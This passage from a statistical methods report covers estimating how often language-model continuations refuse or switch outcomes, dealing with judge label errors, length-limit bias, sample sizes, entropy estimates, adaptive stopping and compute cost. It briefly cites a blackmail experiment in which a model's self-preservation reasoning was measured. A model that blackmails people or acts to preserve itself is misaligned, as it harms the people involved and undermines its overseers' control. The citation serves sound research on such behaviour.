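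A reply's opening can also mislead a language model acting as judge. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) gave 11 judge models pairs of replies that were identical except for an apology added to one, such as "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this", and asked which was safer. The right answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the reply with the apology by a net 97 percentage points, Command R favoured the version without it by 49, and Command R Plus was nearly neutral. The judges were comparing safety rather than labelling refusals, and all are now old, so these figures are not error rates for a current refusal judge. It is easy to run a similar test on a current judge by adding an apology to the start of compliant replies and counting how many labels change.

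### What label errors do to a switch probability

Let $q$ be the true switch probability and $r$ the probability that the judge labels a continuation a refusal. The judge's *sensitivity*, $\mathrm{Se}$, is the probability that it labels a true refusal correctly, and its *specificity*, $\mathrm{Sp}$, is the same for a non-refusal. Refusals contribute $\mathrm{Se}\,q$ to the observed rate, and mislabelled non-refusals contribute the rest:

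$$r = \mathrm{Se}\,q + (1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-q)$$

Solving for $q$ gives

$$q = \frac{r + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}{\mathrm{Se} + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}$$

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.97, and the observed rate is 0.10, the corrected rate is $0.07/0.92$, or about 0.076. The correction lowers the observed rate by nearly a quarter, even though the judge is right at least 95% of the time on either kind of reply.

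The correction is unstable near 0 and 1. At a state where the model never refuses, this judge would label at least one of 16 continuations as a refusal more than a third of the time. If it labels none as refusals, the corrected estimate is −0.03, and if it labels all 16 as refusals, the estimate is 1.05. Replacing these values with 0 and 1 keeps the estimates in range but biases their average.

When the observed rate is near 0 or 1, the corrected rate also depends heavily on error rates that the researcher knows only roughly. Checking 100 non-refusals by hand gives an estimate of the specificity with a standard error of about 0.017. If the specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.97, the corrected rate in the example would be 0.056, and with 0.99 it would be 0.096. At an observed rate of 0.5, the same change moves the corrected rate only from 0.50 to 0.52. The uncertainty is even greater with a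 judge that misses most cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that if the observed rate from such a judge is zero, the true rate could be almost anything.

When fitting a switch coordinate, it is better to leave the counts uncorrected and use $r$ instead of $q$ in the binomial likelihood. The predicted $q$ then stays between 0 and 1, and a stray false refusal at a settled state distorts the fit less.

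All of this assumes the judge has the same error rates at every state. Continuations from one state share a prompt and a prefix, so whatever makes the judge mislabel one may make it mislabel all of them. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), native speakers checked a judge's refusal labels in several Indian languages. The Telugu speaker disagreed with 68 labels, 46 of which came from four prompts.

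Suppose a judge has a specificity of 0.97 because it mislabels every non-refusal on 3% of prompts and none on the rest. On that 3%, a model that never refuses would appear to refuse every time, whether the researcher drew 16 continuations or 1,600. The other prompts have no false refusals to remove, so the correction makes good estimates worse. Human checks should therefore cover a few continuations from each of many prompts. Intervals should also account for errors being grouped by prompt. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrected a model's judgments of whether two review comments were similar, and it resampled whole papers instead of individual pairs. A study of switch probabilities could similarly resample whole prompts.

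### Recent work on correcting judged rates

Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for imperfect screening tests in epidemiology. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. In simulations of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 judged texts and 200 human labels, the 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals from the uncorrected rate almost never did. When GPT-4.1-mini judged real comparisons between chatbots, the corrected intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 0.18 to 0.27 wide.

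They also worked out which texts humans should label. For the judge in the worked example, their approximate rule is that humans should label about seven true non-refusals for every true refusal, because when refusals are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from non-refusals that the judge labels as refusals. With more than two outcomes, the researcher replaces sensitivity and specificity with a matrix that gives the probability of each judged label for each true label, and inverts it. Each row of the outcome table then needs enough human-labelled examples of its own.

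Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared this correction with *prediction-powered inference*, which adjusts the average human label by the difference between two judged rates:

$$\hat q = \bar Y_{\text{human}} + \lambda\,(\hat r_{\text{rest}} - \hat r_{\text{human}})$$

Here $\bar Y_{\text{human}}$ is the true refusal rate in the human-labelled texts, $\hat r_{\text{human}}$ is the judge's rate on those same texts, and $\hat r_{\text{rest}}$ is its rate on the others. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero when the judge is uninformative. On human preferences between pairs of chatbots, the 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the best $\lambda$, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for the Rogan–Gladen correction. The judges were poor, with $\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1$ between 0.14 and 0.46, and the Rogan–Gladen correction divides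 by that number.

Prediction-powered inference suits an average switch probability over many states, if the human-labelled texts are a random sample of the continuations. It doesn't suit correcting a single state's estimate with labels from other states, because Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased when the true rate differs between the labelled texts and the texts being estimated. The judge in the worked example overstates the refusal rate by 0.03 where the model never refuses and understates it by 0.05 where the model always refuses, so adding the same amount to both estimates can't correct them. The Rogan–Gladen formula can correct both, provided the judge's error rates are constant across states.

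In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a case where that condition failed badly. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions. A correction that used error rates shared between the two models put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. The raw rates also put Gemma behind, but by less. Steering could cause the same problem in a resampling study by changing how a model words its refusals, so steered and unsteered continuations need separate human checks. Those checks can't be very small. With 48 labelled texts per condition, *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) obtained an interval from −0.15 to 0.20 for a corrected difference.

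### Stopping a continuation early

To save compute, generation can stop once no further text could change the label. In a multiple-choice task, this happens when the model completes an answer in the required format, as long as the parser always takes the first one. Under the rules in the table, a reply that has given all the requested help is compliant whatever follows. Generation can't stop early at a refusal, because the model could still go on to help.

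Stopping a continuation at an apparent refusal, or when a predictor gives one outcome a high probability, only approximates the label of the full text. If the true probability of that outcome is 0.95 at the stopping point, the label will be wrong one time in twenty. Early stopping makes errors as a judge does, with a sensitivity and specificity relative to the labels of the full texts.

A researcher can measure reversals, where the label changes after the stopping point, by generating a random sample of continuations to the end, finding where the rule would have stopped each one, and comparing the label at that point with the final label. If none of 300 stopped texts later changes its label, the true reversal rate is probably below 1%. The sample should cover many prompts, and the researcher should compare reversals separately for each outcome, because a rule that makes mistakes only on refusals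 shifts the estimated rate even when its overall accuracy is high.

A rule that runs after every sentence has more chances to misfire on long texts. If each check has a 0.5% false-alarm rate and errors are independent, 39% of texts would trigger a false alarm within 100 checks. *TRACE* (2026) tested two detectors that monitor replies during generation. On one of its test sets, most of each detector's false alarms came from the longest fifth of the safe replies.

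### Bias from the length limit

A length limit removes more of whichever outcome takes longer to reach. Let it cut off a share $u_1$ of refusals and $u_0$ of other replies. Dropping the unfinished texts changes the odds of refusal to

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q} \cdot \frac{1-u_1}{1-u_0}$$

If the model refuses 25% of the time, always briefly, and the length limit cuts off 40% of its answers, the refusal rate among finished texts is 0.36. Counting the unfinished texts as refusals would give 0.55, and counting them as non-refusals would give 0.25. The last figure is correct here only because every unfinished text was an answer. A researcher who can't tell whether the unfinished texts were answers or refusals can only place the rate between 0.25 and 0.55.

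Continuations with different outcomes often differ in length. *ShorterBetter* (2025) sampled ten responses to each of 150 maths problems from two small reasoning models and kept the problems that had both right and wrong answers. Wrong responses were on average more than 5,500 tokens longer than right responses to the same problem. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found the same tendency in nearly all the models it tested, even among responses well below the length limit. Dropping unfinished texts would therefore make such models look more accurate.

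Evaluations handle these unfinished texts in at least three ways. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) counts them as failures, *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) excludes them, and *GlyphBench* (2026) accepts any answer it can extract from them. Excluding them can give a higher score than the model would have earned if every unfinished answer had been correct. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) scored a model on groups of six related tasks and counted a group as correct only if all six answers were. The score was 34.9% with unfinished answers counted as wrong, and would have been 36.5% if all of them had been right. Dropping the affected groups gave 38.7%.

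Comparisons are less reliable when the limit affects one condition more than another. A pilot in *Retrieved but not ranked* lost 50% to 53% of answers when the prompt included extra context and 38.6% when it didn't, and the researchers discarded the results.

The first remedy for unfinished responses is a higher token limit. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 512 tokens reduced the share of unfinished responses from 59.2% to 3.0% and increased measured accuracy from 51.6% to 92.0%. The effect isn't always large. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, raising the limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens changed which problems met the paper's difficulty criterion no more than repeating the evaluation did.

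Unfinished continuations can also be resumed from their saved tokens under a higher limit, which gives the same distribution as starting with that limit. Replacing them with new samples until one finishes changes the distribution, because it is equivalent to dropping them. The limit should apply to the total length of the text, including the prefix.

A few texts will never finish, however long the limit, and "cut off" is their true outcome. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) bounds the effect of the limit by multiplying the share of unfinished texts by the difference in pass rate between unfinished and finished ones. The product was large only for a model that produced endless strings of accent marks under adversarial prompts.

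## Deciding how many continuations to draw

Even with perfect labels, an estimated switch probability has sampling error because the researcher draws a limited number of continuations. How many to draw depends on what the estimates are for. A hundred continuations may be too few to compare two states, while two per state can be enough to fit a coordinate over thousands of states.

### The error at one state

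The observed share $k/n$ has variance $q(1-q)/n$, so halving its standard deviation takes four times as many continuations. At $q=0.25$ the standard deviation is 0.11 with 16 continuations, 0.04 with 100 and 0.02 with 400.

The simplest 95% interval puts $k/n$ in place of $q$ in this formula and extends 1.96 standard deviations either way. It breaks down near 0 and 1. For 0 refusals in 16 it has no width at all, as if the researcher knew that the model never refuses. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every value of $q$ that would make the observed share unsurprising:

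$$\left|\frac{k}{n} - q\right| \le z\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

Here $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in $q$, whose two roots are the ends of the interval. With $\hat q = k/n$, they are

$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}\left(\hat q + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right)$$

| Continuations | No refusals | A quarter refuse | Half refuse |
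|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 to 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| 32 | 0 to 0.11 | 0.13 to 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.66 |
| 100 | 0 to 0.04 | 0.18 to 0.34 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 400 | 0 to 0.01 | 0.21 to 0.29 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

The interval for 4 refusals in 16, the report's opening example, therefore runs from 0.10 to 0.50. With only five replies, the number Larsen drew at each temperature, zero refusals would still be consistent with a probability as high as 0.43. Even 100 continuations without a refusal are consistent with a probability of 0.03 or 0.0001, so estimating outcomes that rare requires the special methods in the next section.

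Comparing two states takes more continuations than measuring one, because both estimates contribute error. If both switch probabilities are near 0.5 and each estimate uses 100 continuations, the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of 0.07. If a steering vector, for example, changed the switch probability by 0.1, that change would be only 1.4 standard deviations from zero, compared with 2 if each estimate used 200 continuations.

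Detecting a large jump takes far fewer continuations. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* repeated its search for abrupt changes with random subsets of its 30 completions per alternative token. It found similar numbers of changes with 10 to 20 completions, which would have reduced the sampling by one third to two thirds. Some of this agreement is expected, because a subset of 20 contains two thirds of the full set. But a shift from an even split to near certainty should be visible with 10 completions.

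### Many states or many continuations

Suppose a researcher picks states at random from a large collection and draws $n$ continuations from each. The observed shares will vary because the states have different switch probabilities and because each share has its own sampling error. For a given state, $k/n$ has mean $q$ and variance $q(1-q)/n$. By the law of total variance, the variance across the whole collection is the variance of those means plus the average of those variances:

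$$\mathrm{Var}(k/n) = \mathrm{Var}(q) + \frac{E[q(1-q)]}{n}$$

Let $B = \mathrm{Var}(q)$ be the variance in switch probability $q$ between states, and let $W = E[q(1-q)]$ be the variance within them. With $n$ continuations from each of $m$ independent states, the average share that switch has variance $(B + W/n)/m$. Drawing more continuations per state shrinks only the $W/n$ term.

Let each new state cost $c_s$, for writing the base path and storing the activations, and each continuation $c_c$. The total cost is $m(c_s + n c_c)$. For a fixed budget, the variance of the average is then proportional to

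$$\left(B + \frac{W}{n}\right)(c_s + n c_c) = Bc_s + Wc_c + nBc_c + \frac{Wc_s}{n}$$

Only the last two terms depend on $n$. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_s}{c_c}\cdot\frac{W}{B}}$$

If $q$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1, then $B = 1/12$ and $W = 1/6$. If obtaining a state takes as much compute as drawing one continuation, $n^* = \sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4. The nearest whole numbers, one and two continuations per state, are equally efficient. For the same precision, four would take 25% more compute, 16 would take 3.2 times as much, and 100 would take 17 times as much.

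The best number of continuations per state, $n^*$, rises when each new state takes more compute. If a new state takes as much compute as 20 continuations, because it needs its own long base path, $n^*$ is about 6. It also rises when the states have similar switch probabilities, since another state then adds little variety. For switch probabilities averaging 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.1, $n^*$ is about 4 if a new state and a continuation take equal compute. When most endings are already decided, $B$ is large, $W$ is small, and one continuation per state is best.

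This formula applies to estimating an average. Fitting a coordinate has no equally simple rule, but the same trade-off exists. Sixteen continuations from one state are exactly as informative as single continuations from 16 states with the same feature values, provided the features capture everything that affects the switch probability. Otherwise they are less informative, because all 16 share the effect of whatever the features miss. Peters and Trout's aimless shooting is an extreme case of spreading continuations over many states, with one outcome per shot.

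### One continuation per sentence

Macar and colleagues drew 100 continuations per sentence to measure individual sentences in their blackmail experiment. In a study of hiring decisions, they drew one continuation per sentence from thousands of reasoning traces.

The model, Qwen3-8B, read a short job description, a candidate's name and a résumé, then decided whether to offer an interview for a mid-level IT position. Each résumé appeared with four names, stereotypically Black or White and female or male. The researchers ran each prompt 100 times and kept eight that produced varying answers, averaging 46.3% yes. They then generated 500 reasoning traces for each combination of résumé and name, or 2,000 per résumé, and resampled once from the start of every sentence. After replacing names and pronouns with neutral words, they grouped each résumé's sentences by meaning into 32 clusters.

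For a cluster $C$, they estimated the average change in the probability of a yes:

$$\mathrm{Effect}(C) = E_{i \in C}\left[q(s_i) - q(s_{i-1})\right]$$

Here $s_{i-1}$ and $s_i$ are the states just before and just after sentence $i$. The estimate for one sentence is nearly all noise because it is the difference between two single outcomes. It can only be −1, 0 or 1, and its standard deviation is about 0.7 when $q$ is near 0.5. But these errors average out over a cluster. If each trace had 20 sentences, the average cluster would contain 1,250 sentences, and independent errors would give the cluster's estimated effect a standard deviation of about 0.02.

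Sentences that described the candidate as overqualified made a no much more likely. Information unrelated to the job, such as being bilingual, often lowered the candidate's chances too. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a no 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already settled the answer. A simple correlation between sentences and final answers would have greatly overstated its effect.

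Sentences that favoured an interview were also somewhat more common in traces about Black women than in traces about White men. The correlation across clusters was 0.25, and its direction matches the bias that earlier work found in the decisions themselves. Sampling noise in the estimated effects pulls this correlation towards zero, so the true correlation may be stronger.

The pooled design can't show whether a cluster's effect is the same for all its sentences. An average of −0.05 could come from a small effect everywhere or from a large effect in a few traces.

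### Why every state should have at least two

The same limitation applies to a switch coordinate. A coordinate predicts 0.4 for both kinds of prompt described earlier, which have identical feature values but switch probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. With one continuation from each state, 40% of the continuations are refusals, the same share as if the prediction were right for every state, and adding more states would not reveal the difference.

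Drawing two continuations per state shows whether the switch probability varies between states. If every state has a probability of 0.4, the two outcomes differ 48% of the time. If the states are split evenly between 0.2 and 0.6, they differ 40% of the time. With 300 states, that gap of 8 percentage points is nearly three standard errors.

More generally, let $f$ be the predicted probability and $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ the outcomes of two independent continuations from a state. Since each has mean $q$,

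$$E[(Y_1-f)(Y_2-f)] = (q-f)^2$$

Averaging this product over states estimates the coordinate's squared error without the sampling noise, as long as those outcomes were not used in the fit. The average is 0.04 in the split example and would be zero if every state had a probability of 0.4. The squared error of a single outcome instead averages $(q-f)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is 0.24 in both cases.

A researcher with only one outcome per prompt can still detect a misfit if they have measured the missing variable. For example, if they knew which kind each prompt was, comparing refusal rates by kind would be enough. But they can't tell how much variation remains after accounting for every measured variable.

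A study that can draw 16,000 continuations could therefore use half for fitting, with two from each of 4,000 states. It could use the other half to test the coordinate at 80 states from new prompts, with 100 continuations each, so that every test estimate would have a standard deviation of at most 0.05. Jung and colleagues divided their work similarly, with 500 simulations from each configuration in their final check. Even if the coordinate were perfect, about four of the 80 test estimates would have 95% intervals that missed its predictions by chance.

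### States that share a prompt

The calculations so far assume independent states, but states from one prompt share its wording, and states from one base path share most of their tokens as well. The martingale property shows how strong the second kind of dependence is. Where it holds, the covariance between the switch probability at one token, $q_t$, and at a later token, $q_u$, equals $\mathrm{Var}(q_t)$, so

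$$\mathrm{Corr}(q_t, q_u) = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(q_u)}}$$

where the variances are taken across base paths. If the variance is 0.05 at token 50 and 0.10 at token 100, the correlation is 0.71. Once the outcome has settled in every text, the variance stops growing and all later states are perfectly correlated.

To see what this does to precision, divide the variance between states into a part $B_p$ between prompts and a part $B_s$ between states of the same prompt. With $P$ prompts, $b$ states per prompt and $n$ continuations per state, and treating the states of a prompt as equally correlated, the overall average has variance

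$$\frac{1}{P}\left(B_p + \frac{B_s}{b} + \frac{W}{bn}\right)$$

The table uses the evenly spread switch probabilities from before, with $B_p = 0.05$, $B_s = 0.033$ and $W = 0.167$.

| Prompts | States per prompt | Continuations per state | Total continuations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.035 |
| 50 | 20 | 16 | 16,000 | 0.032 |
| 200 | 20 | 4 | 16,000 | 0.016 |
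| 800 | 20 | 1 | 16,000 | 0.009 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 2 | 16,000 | 0.006 |

With 50 prompts, increasing the number of continuations per prompt from 20 to 320 reduces the standard error by only 7%. Spreading the same 16,000 continuations over 2,000 prompts makes it five times smaller.

Survey statisticians express the loss as a *design effect*, the factor by which dependence multiplies the variance. With one continuation per state it is

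$$1 + (b-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes from two states of the same prompt. In the table's first row, $\rho = 0.05/0.25 = 0.2$ and the design effect is 4.8, so the 1,000 outcomes are worth about 208 independent ones.

A bootstrap over prompts accounts for this dependence without a formula. The researcher draws $P$ prompts at random with replacement, keeping all of each prompt's states and counts, and recalculates the result. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Resampling individual states or continuations would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) computed this kind of interval by resampling whole questions, with one reasoning trace per question. The interval covers only the variation between prompts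 like those in the study. It also tends to be too narrow when there are few prompts, so it would not have been reliable for a study of four problems such as Zur and colleagues'.

### Entropy from small counts

Researchers often summarize the outcomes at a state by their entropy, $H = -\sum_j q_j \ln q_j$, which is 0 when one outcome is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Each observed share $\hat q_j$ is an unbiased estimate of $q_j$, but the entropy calculated from the shares is too low on average. Chance makes a small sample look more uneven than the distribution behind it, and some possible answers don't appear at all. For $K$ possible outcomes, the shortfall is approximately

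$$H - E[\hat H] \approx \frac{K-1}{2n}$$

With two equally likely outcomes and 16 continuations, the entropy estimate averages 0.66, while the true entropy is 0.69. With ten equally likely answers, the true entropy is 2.30, but the estimate averages 1.97 with 16 continuations and 2.15 with 32.

The error in an entropy estimate usually changes along a text. If many answers are possible early on, the estimate there is much too low, but it is exact at the end, where one answer is certain. An entropy curve from 16 continuations will then understate how much uncertainty the reasoning removed.

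*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* examines whether the probability of the correct answer rises as entropy falls. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues drew 16 continuations at each checkpoint in a reasoning trace. Within each trace, they correlated the entropy of the answers with the surprisal of the correct one, $-\ln q_{\text{correct}}$. They acknowledge that the estimates are biased but consider them good enough for comparing trends. As a check, they repeated the analysis with 32 continuations for four models on grade-school maths problems.

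| Model | Correlation with 16 continuations | Correlation with 32 continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.682 | 0.635 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 0.744 | 0.831 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 0.795 | 0.711 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 0.522 | 0.506 |

All four correlations stayed clearly positive, which supports the paper's conclusion. But the comparison can't measure the entropy bias, because the rerun also changed the spacing of the checkpoints and used only 100 problems. A correlation would also stay the same if every entropy were too low by the same amount, such as 0.3. A direct check would be to draw 32 continuations at each checkpoint and compare the entropy from all 32 with the average entropy from random halves.

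The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, has the opposite bias. It is 0 for two identical distributions, but its estimate averages about 0.01 with two common outcomes and 100 continuations on each side. In the blackmail experiment, Macar and colleagues measured divergences of about 0.001 to 0.003 for self-preservation sentences. Noise alone could produce values that small, which is consistent with their conclusion that these sentences had a negligible effect.

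The divergence would have been useless in the hiring study because, with one continuation on each side, it is either zero or infinite, and averaging over a cluster doesn't fix that. The signed difference in yes rates is unbiased, so its errors cancel in that average.

### The plain count and two weighted versions

The plain count is unbiased because each continuation refuses with probability $q$, so the expected share of refusals is also $q$. It may seem wasteful to give a likely continuation the same weight as an unlikely one when the model supplies their probabilities. But the sampler has already taken those probabilities into account, by producing likely continuations more often. Weighting each sampled continuation by its own probability counts that probability twice. As $n$ grows, the weighted share approaches

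$$\frac{\sum_c p(c \mid s)^2\, Y(c)}{\sum_c p(c \mid s)^2}$$

where $Y(c)$ is 1 if continuation $c$ refuses and 0 otherwise. This is the refusal rate under a different distribution, one that squares the probability of every whole text. Suppose the model refuses with probability 0.4, always in the same words, and otherwise gives one of 100 equally likely answers. The plain count estimates 0.4, but the weighted share approaches 0.98.

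The formula in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* multiplies each completion's outcome by the completion's probability and adds up the results. This is correct if the sum covers every possible completion. If the sum covers only the 30 sampled completions, it counts probability twice, because more probable completions are already sampled more often. The paper's description of histograms weighted by sample probability is consistent with this second reading. The weights could be extreme. If two completions of 100 tokens differ by 0.1 in average log-probability per token, one gets about 22,000 times the weight of the other.

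The published results suggest that the actual calculation was closer to a plain count, which could be checked in the code. For two examples, the paper compares its outcome distribution at the start of the text with a histogram of 300 complete responses and reports that they match. Such a match would be unlikely if one or two completions dominated the weights.

The formula also weights each alternative token by its next-token probability. This weight does belong there because the method draws 30 completions after every alternative, however likely it is, so the sampling itself doesn't account for the token's probability.

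A formula for scoring mathematical reasoning tilts the count in the other direction. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, created training data for a model that judges each step of a solution. They argue that the share of correct continuations is imprecise when $n$ is small, and they replace it with

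$$\frac{\sum_{i} \ell_i Y_i}{\sum_{i} \ell_i}$$

where $Y_i$ is 1 for a correct continuation and $\ell_i$ is the logarithm of the continuation's perplexity. This equals its average surprisal per token, which is larger for less likely text, so less likely continuations count for more. As $n$ grows, the result approaches $q\,E[\ell \mid Y=1]/E[\ell]$, which is $q$ only if correct and incorrect continuations are equally surprising on average. If the average is 0.2 for correct ones and 0.4 for incorrect ones, a true probability of 0.5 becomes 0.33.

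The weights also don't prevent a small sample from giving an extreme estimate by chance. The result is still 0 if no continuation is correct and 1 if all are, as with the plain count. Sun and colleagues then divide the value at each step by the value at the start of the problem, which may cancel some of the distortion, and mark the step as wrong if the ratio is 0.5 or less. Their trained model performed well with only 50,000 labelled steps, but this isn't evidence for the weighting, because the result reflects the whole procedure, including the threshold and the choice of problems.

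### Letting early results decide the number

Adaptive sampling draws fewer continuations from states where the first few agree. *From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used it to estimate how often a partial maths solution leads to the correct answer. The method starts with six continuations and groups them into three clusters by length and average token probability. It calculates the half-width of the Wilson interval for each cluster and combines the half-widths into an uncertainty for the whole state. Sampling stops when the combined uncertainty or every cluster's half-width falls to a threshold, or when the total reaches 32 continuations.

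States with estimated switch probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 received an average of 20.0 continuations, while those below 0.2 received 6.9 and those above 0.8 received 7.1. A fixed design would typically draw 16 for every state.

The clusters affect only when sampling stops. The method can't request a continuation from a particular cluster, so it samples from the state as usual and assigns each new text to the nearest one. The final estimate weights each cluster's success rate by its size. With $k_j$ successes among $n_j$ continuations in cluster $j$,

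$$\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\cdot\frac{k_j}{n_j} = \frac{\sum_j k_j}{n}$$

which is the plain count again.

The low averages for decided states are hard to reconcile with a strict stopping rule. Ma and colleagues give a threshold of 0.1 and mention 95% intervals as an example. At that confidence level, six identical outcomes leave an uncertainty of about 0.19 however they are clustered, so sampling would have to continue. An average of seven implies a lower confidence level or a looser rule. Six failures in six are weak evidence in any case, since their 95% Wilson interval extends to 0.39.

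Stopping early when the outcomes agree also biases the estimates towards 0 and 1. For example, a simplified rule might draw six continuations, stop if all six end the same way, and otherwise continue to 32. At a state with $q=0.1$, the first six contain no refusal 53% of the time, and the estimate is then 0. The other estimates are too high on average, because each includes at least one refusal among its first six, but not by enough to compensate, so the overall average is 0.057. At $q=0.25$ the average is 0.21, and at $q=0.9$ it is 0.94.

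Stopping after a set number of successes can reduce the number of continuations needed, but it creates a different bias. Sun and colleagues drew 16 continuations, then continued until at least ten were correct or they reached 72. This took about half as many continuations as a similar search that always used 48, and checked almost as many steps. The bias arises because sampling tends to stop just after a lucky run, which makes the share of successes too high on average. With a true probability of 0.25 and no minimum or maximum number of continuations, the share averages about 0.27 when sampling stops at the tenth success and 0.46 when it stops at the first. When sampling stops exactly at the $r$th success, after $n$ continuations, $(r-1)/(n-1)$ is an unbiased estimate.

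These biases affect the share at each state, but they need not affect a fitted coordinate. The decision to stop depends only on outcomes already recorded, so the stopping rule multiplies the likelihood by a factor that doesn't involve $q$. The rest of the likelihood is the usual $q^k(1-q)^{n-k}$, and maximizing it over many states still recovers a correctly specified coordinate. For a group of states that all have $q=0.1$, the fit divides their total refusals by their total continuations. Under the six-or-32 rule, these states average 1.8 refusals and 18.2 continuations each, so the fit recovers $q=0.1$.

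The fit must therefore weight each state in proportion to its number of continuations. Ma and colleagues weighted every state equally when they trained their model on the estimated shares. Under the simplified rule, a model trained this way would predict 0.057 for those states. Multiplying each state's term in the loss by $n$ would remove this bias.

For a plot of individual states, a researcher can use the first few continuations to choose $n$ and then estimate $q$ from new ones only. An ordinary confidence interval is unreliable if the researcher checks it after each continuation and stops when it excludes some value. With unlimited sampling, the 95% interval for a state with $q=0.5$ would eventually exclude 0.5.

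The best adaptive rule also depends on whether the final result is a probability or log-odds. Ma and colleagues' method draws more continuations when $q$ is near 0.5, which suits estimates of $q$ itself. But a switch coordinate predicts log-odds, and estimating log-odds with equal precision would take about five times as many continuations at $q=0.05$ as at $q=0.5$. An interval-width rule draws the fewest continuations when $q$ is near 0 or 1, so its log-odds estimates are least certain there.

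## Reducing the cost and handling rare outcomes

Generating continuations takes most of the compute in a resampling study. With $m$ states, $n$ continuations per state and a mean continuation length of $L$ tokens, the model generates $mnL$ tokens. Processing the prefixes, whose mean length is $P$ tokens, adds $mP$ tokens if the software processes each prefix once, or $mnP$ if it reprocesses the prefix for every continuation.

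### The token bill

The table assumes continuations of 400 tokens and prefixes of 1,500.

| Design | Continuations | Generated tokens | Prefix tokens with caching | Prefix tokens without caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 from each of 2,000 states | 32,000 | 12.8 million | 3 million | 48 million |
| 2 from each of 4,000 states and 100 from each of 80 | 16,000 | 6.4 million | 6.1 million | 24 million |

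The bottom row shows the design suggested in the previous section for fitting and testing a coordinate. It generates half as many tokens but processes twice as many prefixes, so caching saves less. A judge model that reads every continuation adds at least as many tokens as the model generated.

Following a single text closely can be much more expensive. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* used about a million tokens per base path, so 12.8 million tokens would cover only about 13 texts. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues give a formula for their own design. With $N$ continuations every $s$ tokens along a text of $K$ tokens, the number of continuations is

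$$N\left(\left\lceil \frac{K}{s} \right\rceil + 1\right)$$

and the number of generated tokens grows as $NK^2/s$, because a longer text has more checkpoints and each continuation also has further to run. They used $N=16$ and $s=16$. If each continuation is as long as the rest of the base path, a 240-token text needs about 31,000 generated tokens, a 600-token text about 185,000, and a 10,000-token chain of thought about 50 million. Using 20 evenly spaced checkpoints for the longest text would reduce its total to about 1.7 million.

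### Caching and batching shared prefixes

All continuations from a state have the same prefix, so they can share its key-value cache. In the first design, this avoids processing 45 million tokens. This saves less time than avoiding the generation of 45 million tokens would, because a model processes prefix tokens in parallel but generates new tokens one after another. Open inference programs such as vLLM and SGLang detect repeated prefixes and reuse their caches automatically.

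Sharing the prefix also saves memory. Llama 3.1 8B stores about 131 kilobytes of keys and values per token in 16-bit precision. Sixteen continuations with separate copies of a 1,500-token prefix would need about 4 gigabytes by the time each had generated 400 tokens. With one shared copy they would need about 1 gigabyte, so the same GPU can run more of them at once. Larger batches are more efficient because the GPU reads the model's weights once per step for the whole batch.

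States from the same text can share a cache too. Suppose the 2,000 states come from 500 texts, each cut at tokens 1,200, 1,400, 1,600 and 1,800. The longest prefix contains the other three, so the software processes only 900,000 prefix tokens instead of 3 million. This works best if the researcher submits all requests for a text together, before the software deletes its cache to make room for other texts.

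### Labels from texts already generated

A finished text provides an outcome for each of its prefixes. If the model wrote a reply that ended in refusal, "refusal" is one valid draw from the state at token 10, from the state at token 11, and so on. The base path therefore adds a seventeenth outcome to each state with 16 continuations, without further sampling. Every continuation also passes through new states, so the 32,000 continuations in the first design provide about 12.8 million labelled prefixes.

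These labels are far from independent, because all the prefixes of a text share one outcome. Let $Y$ be that outcome and $q_t$ the switch probability at token $t$. The error in using $Y$ as an estimate of $q_t$ is $Y - q_t$. For a later token $u$, the martingale property gives

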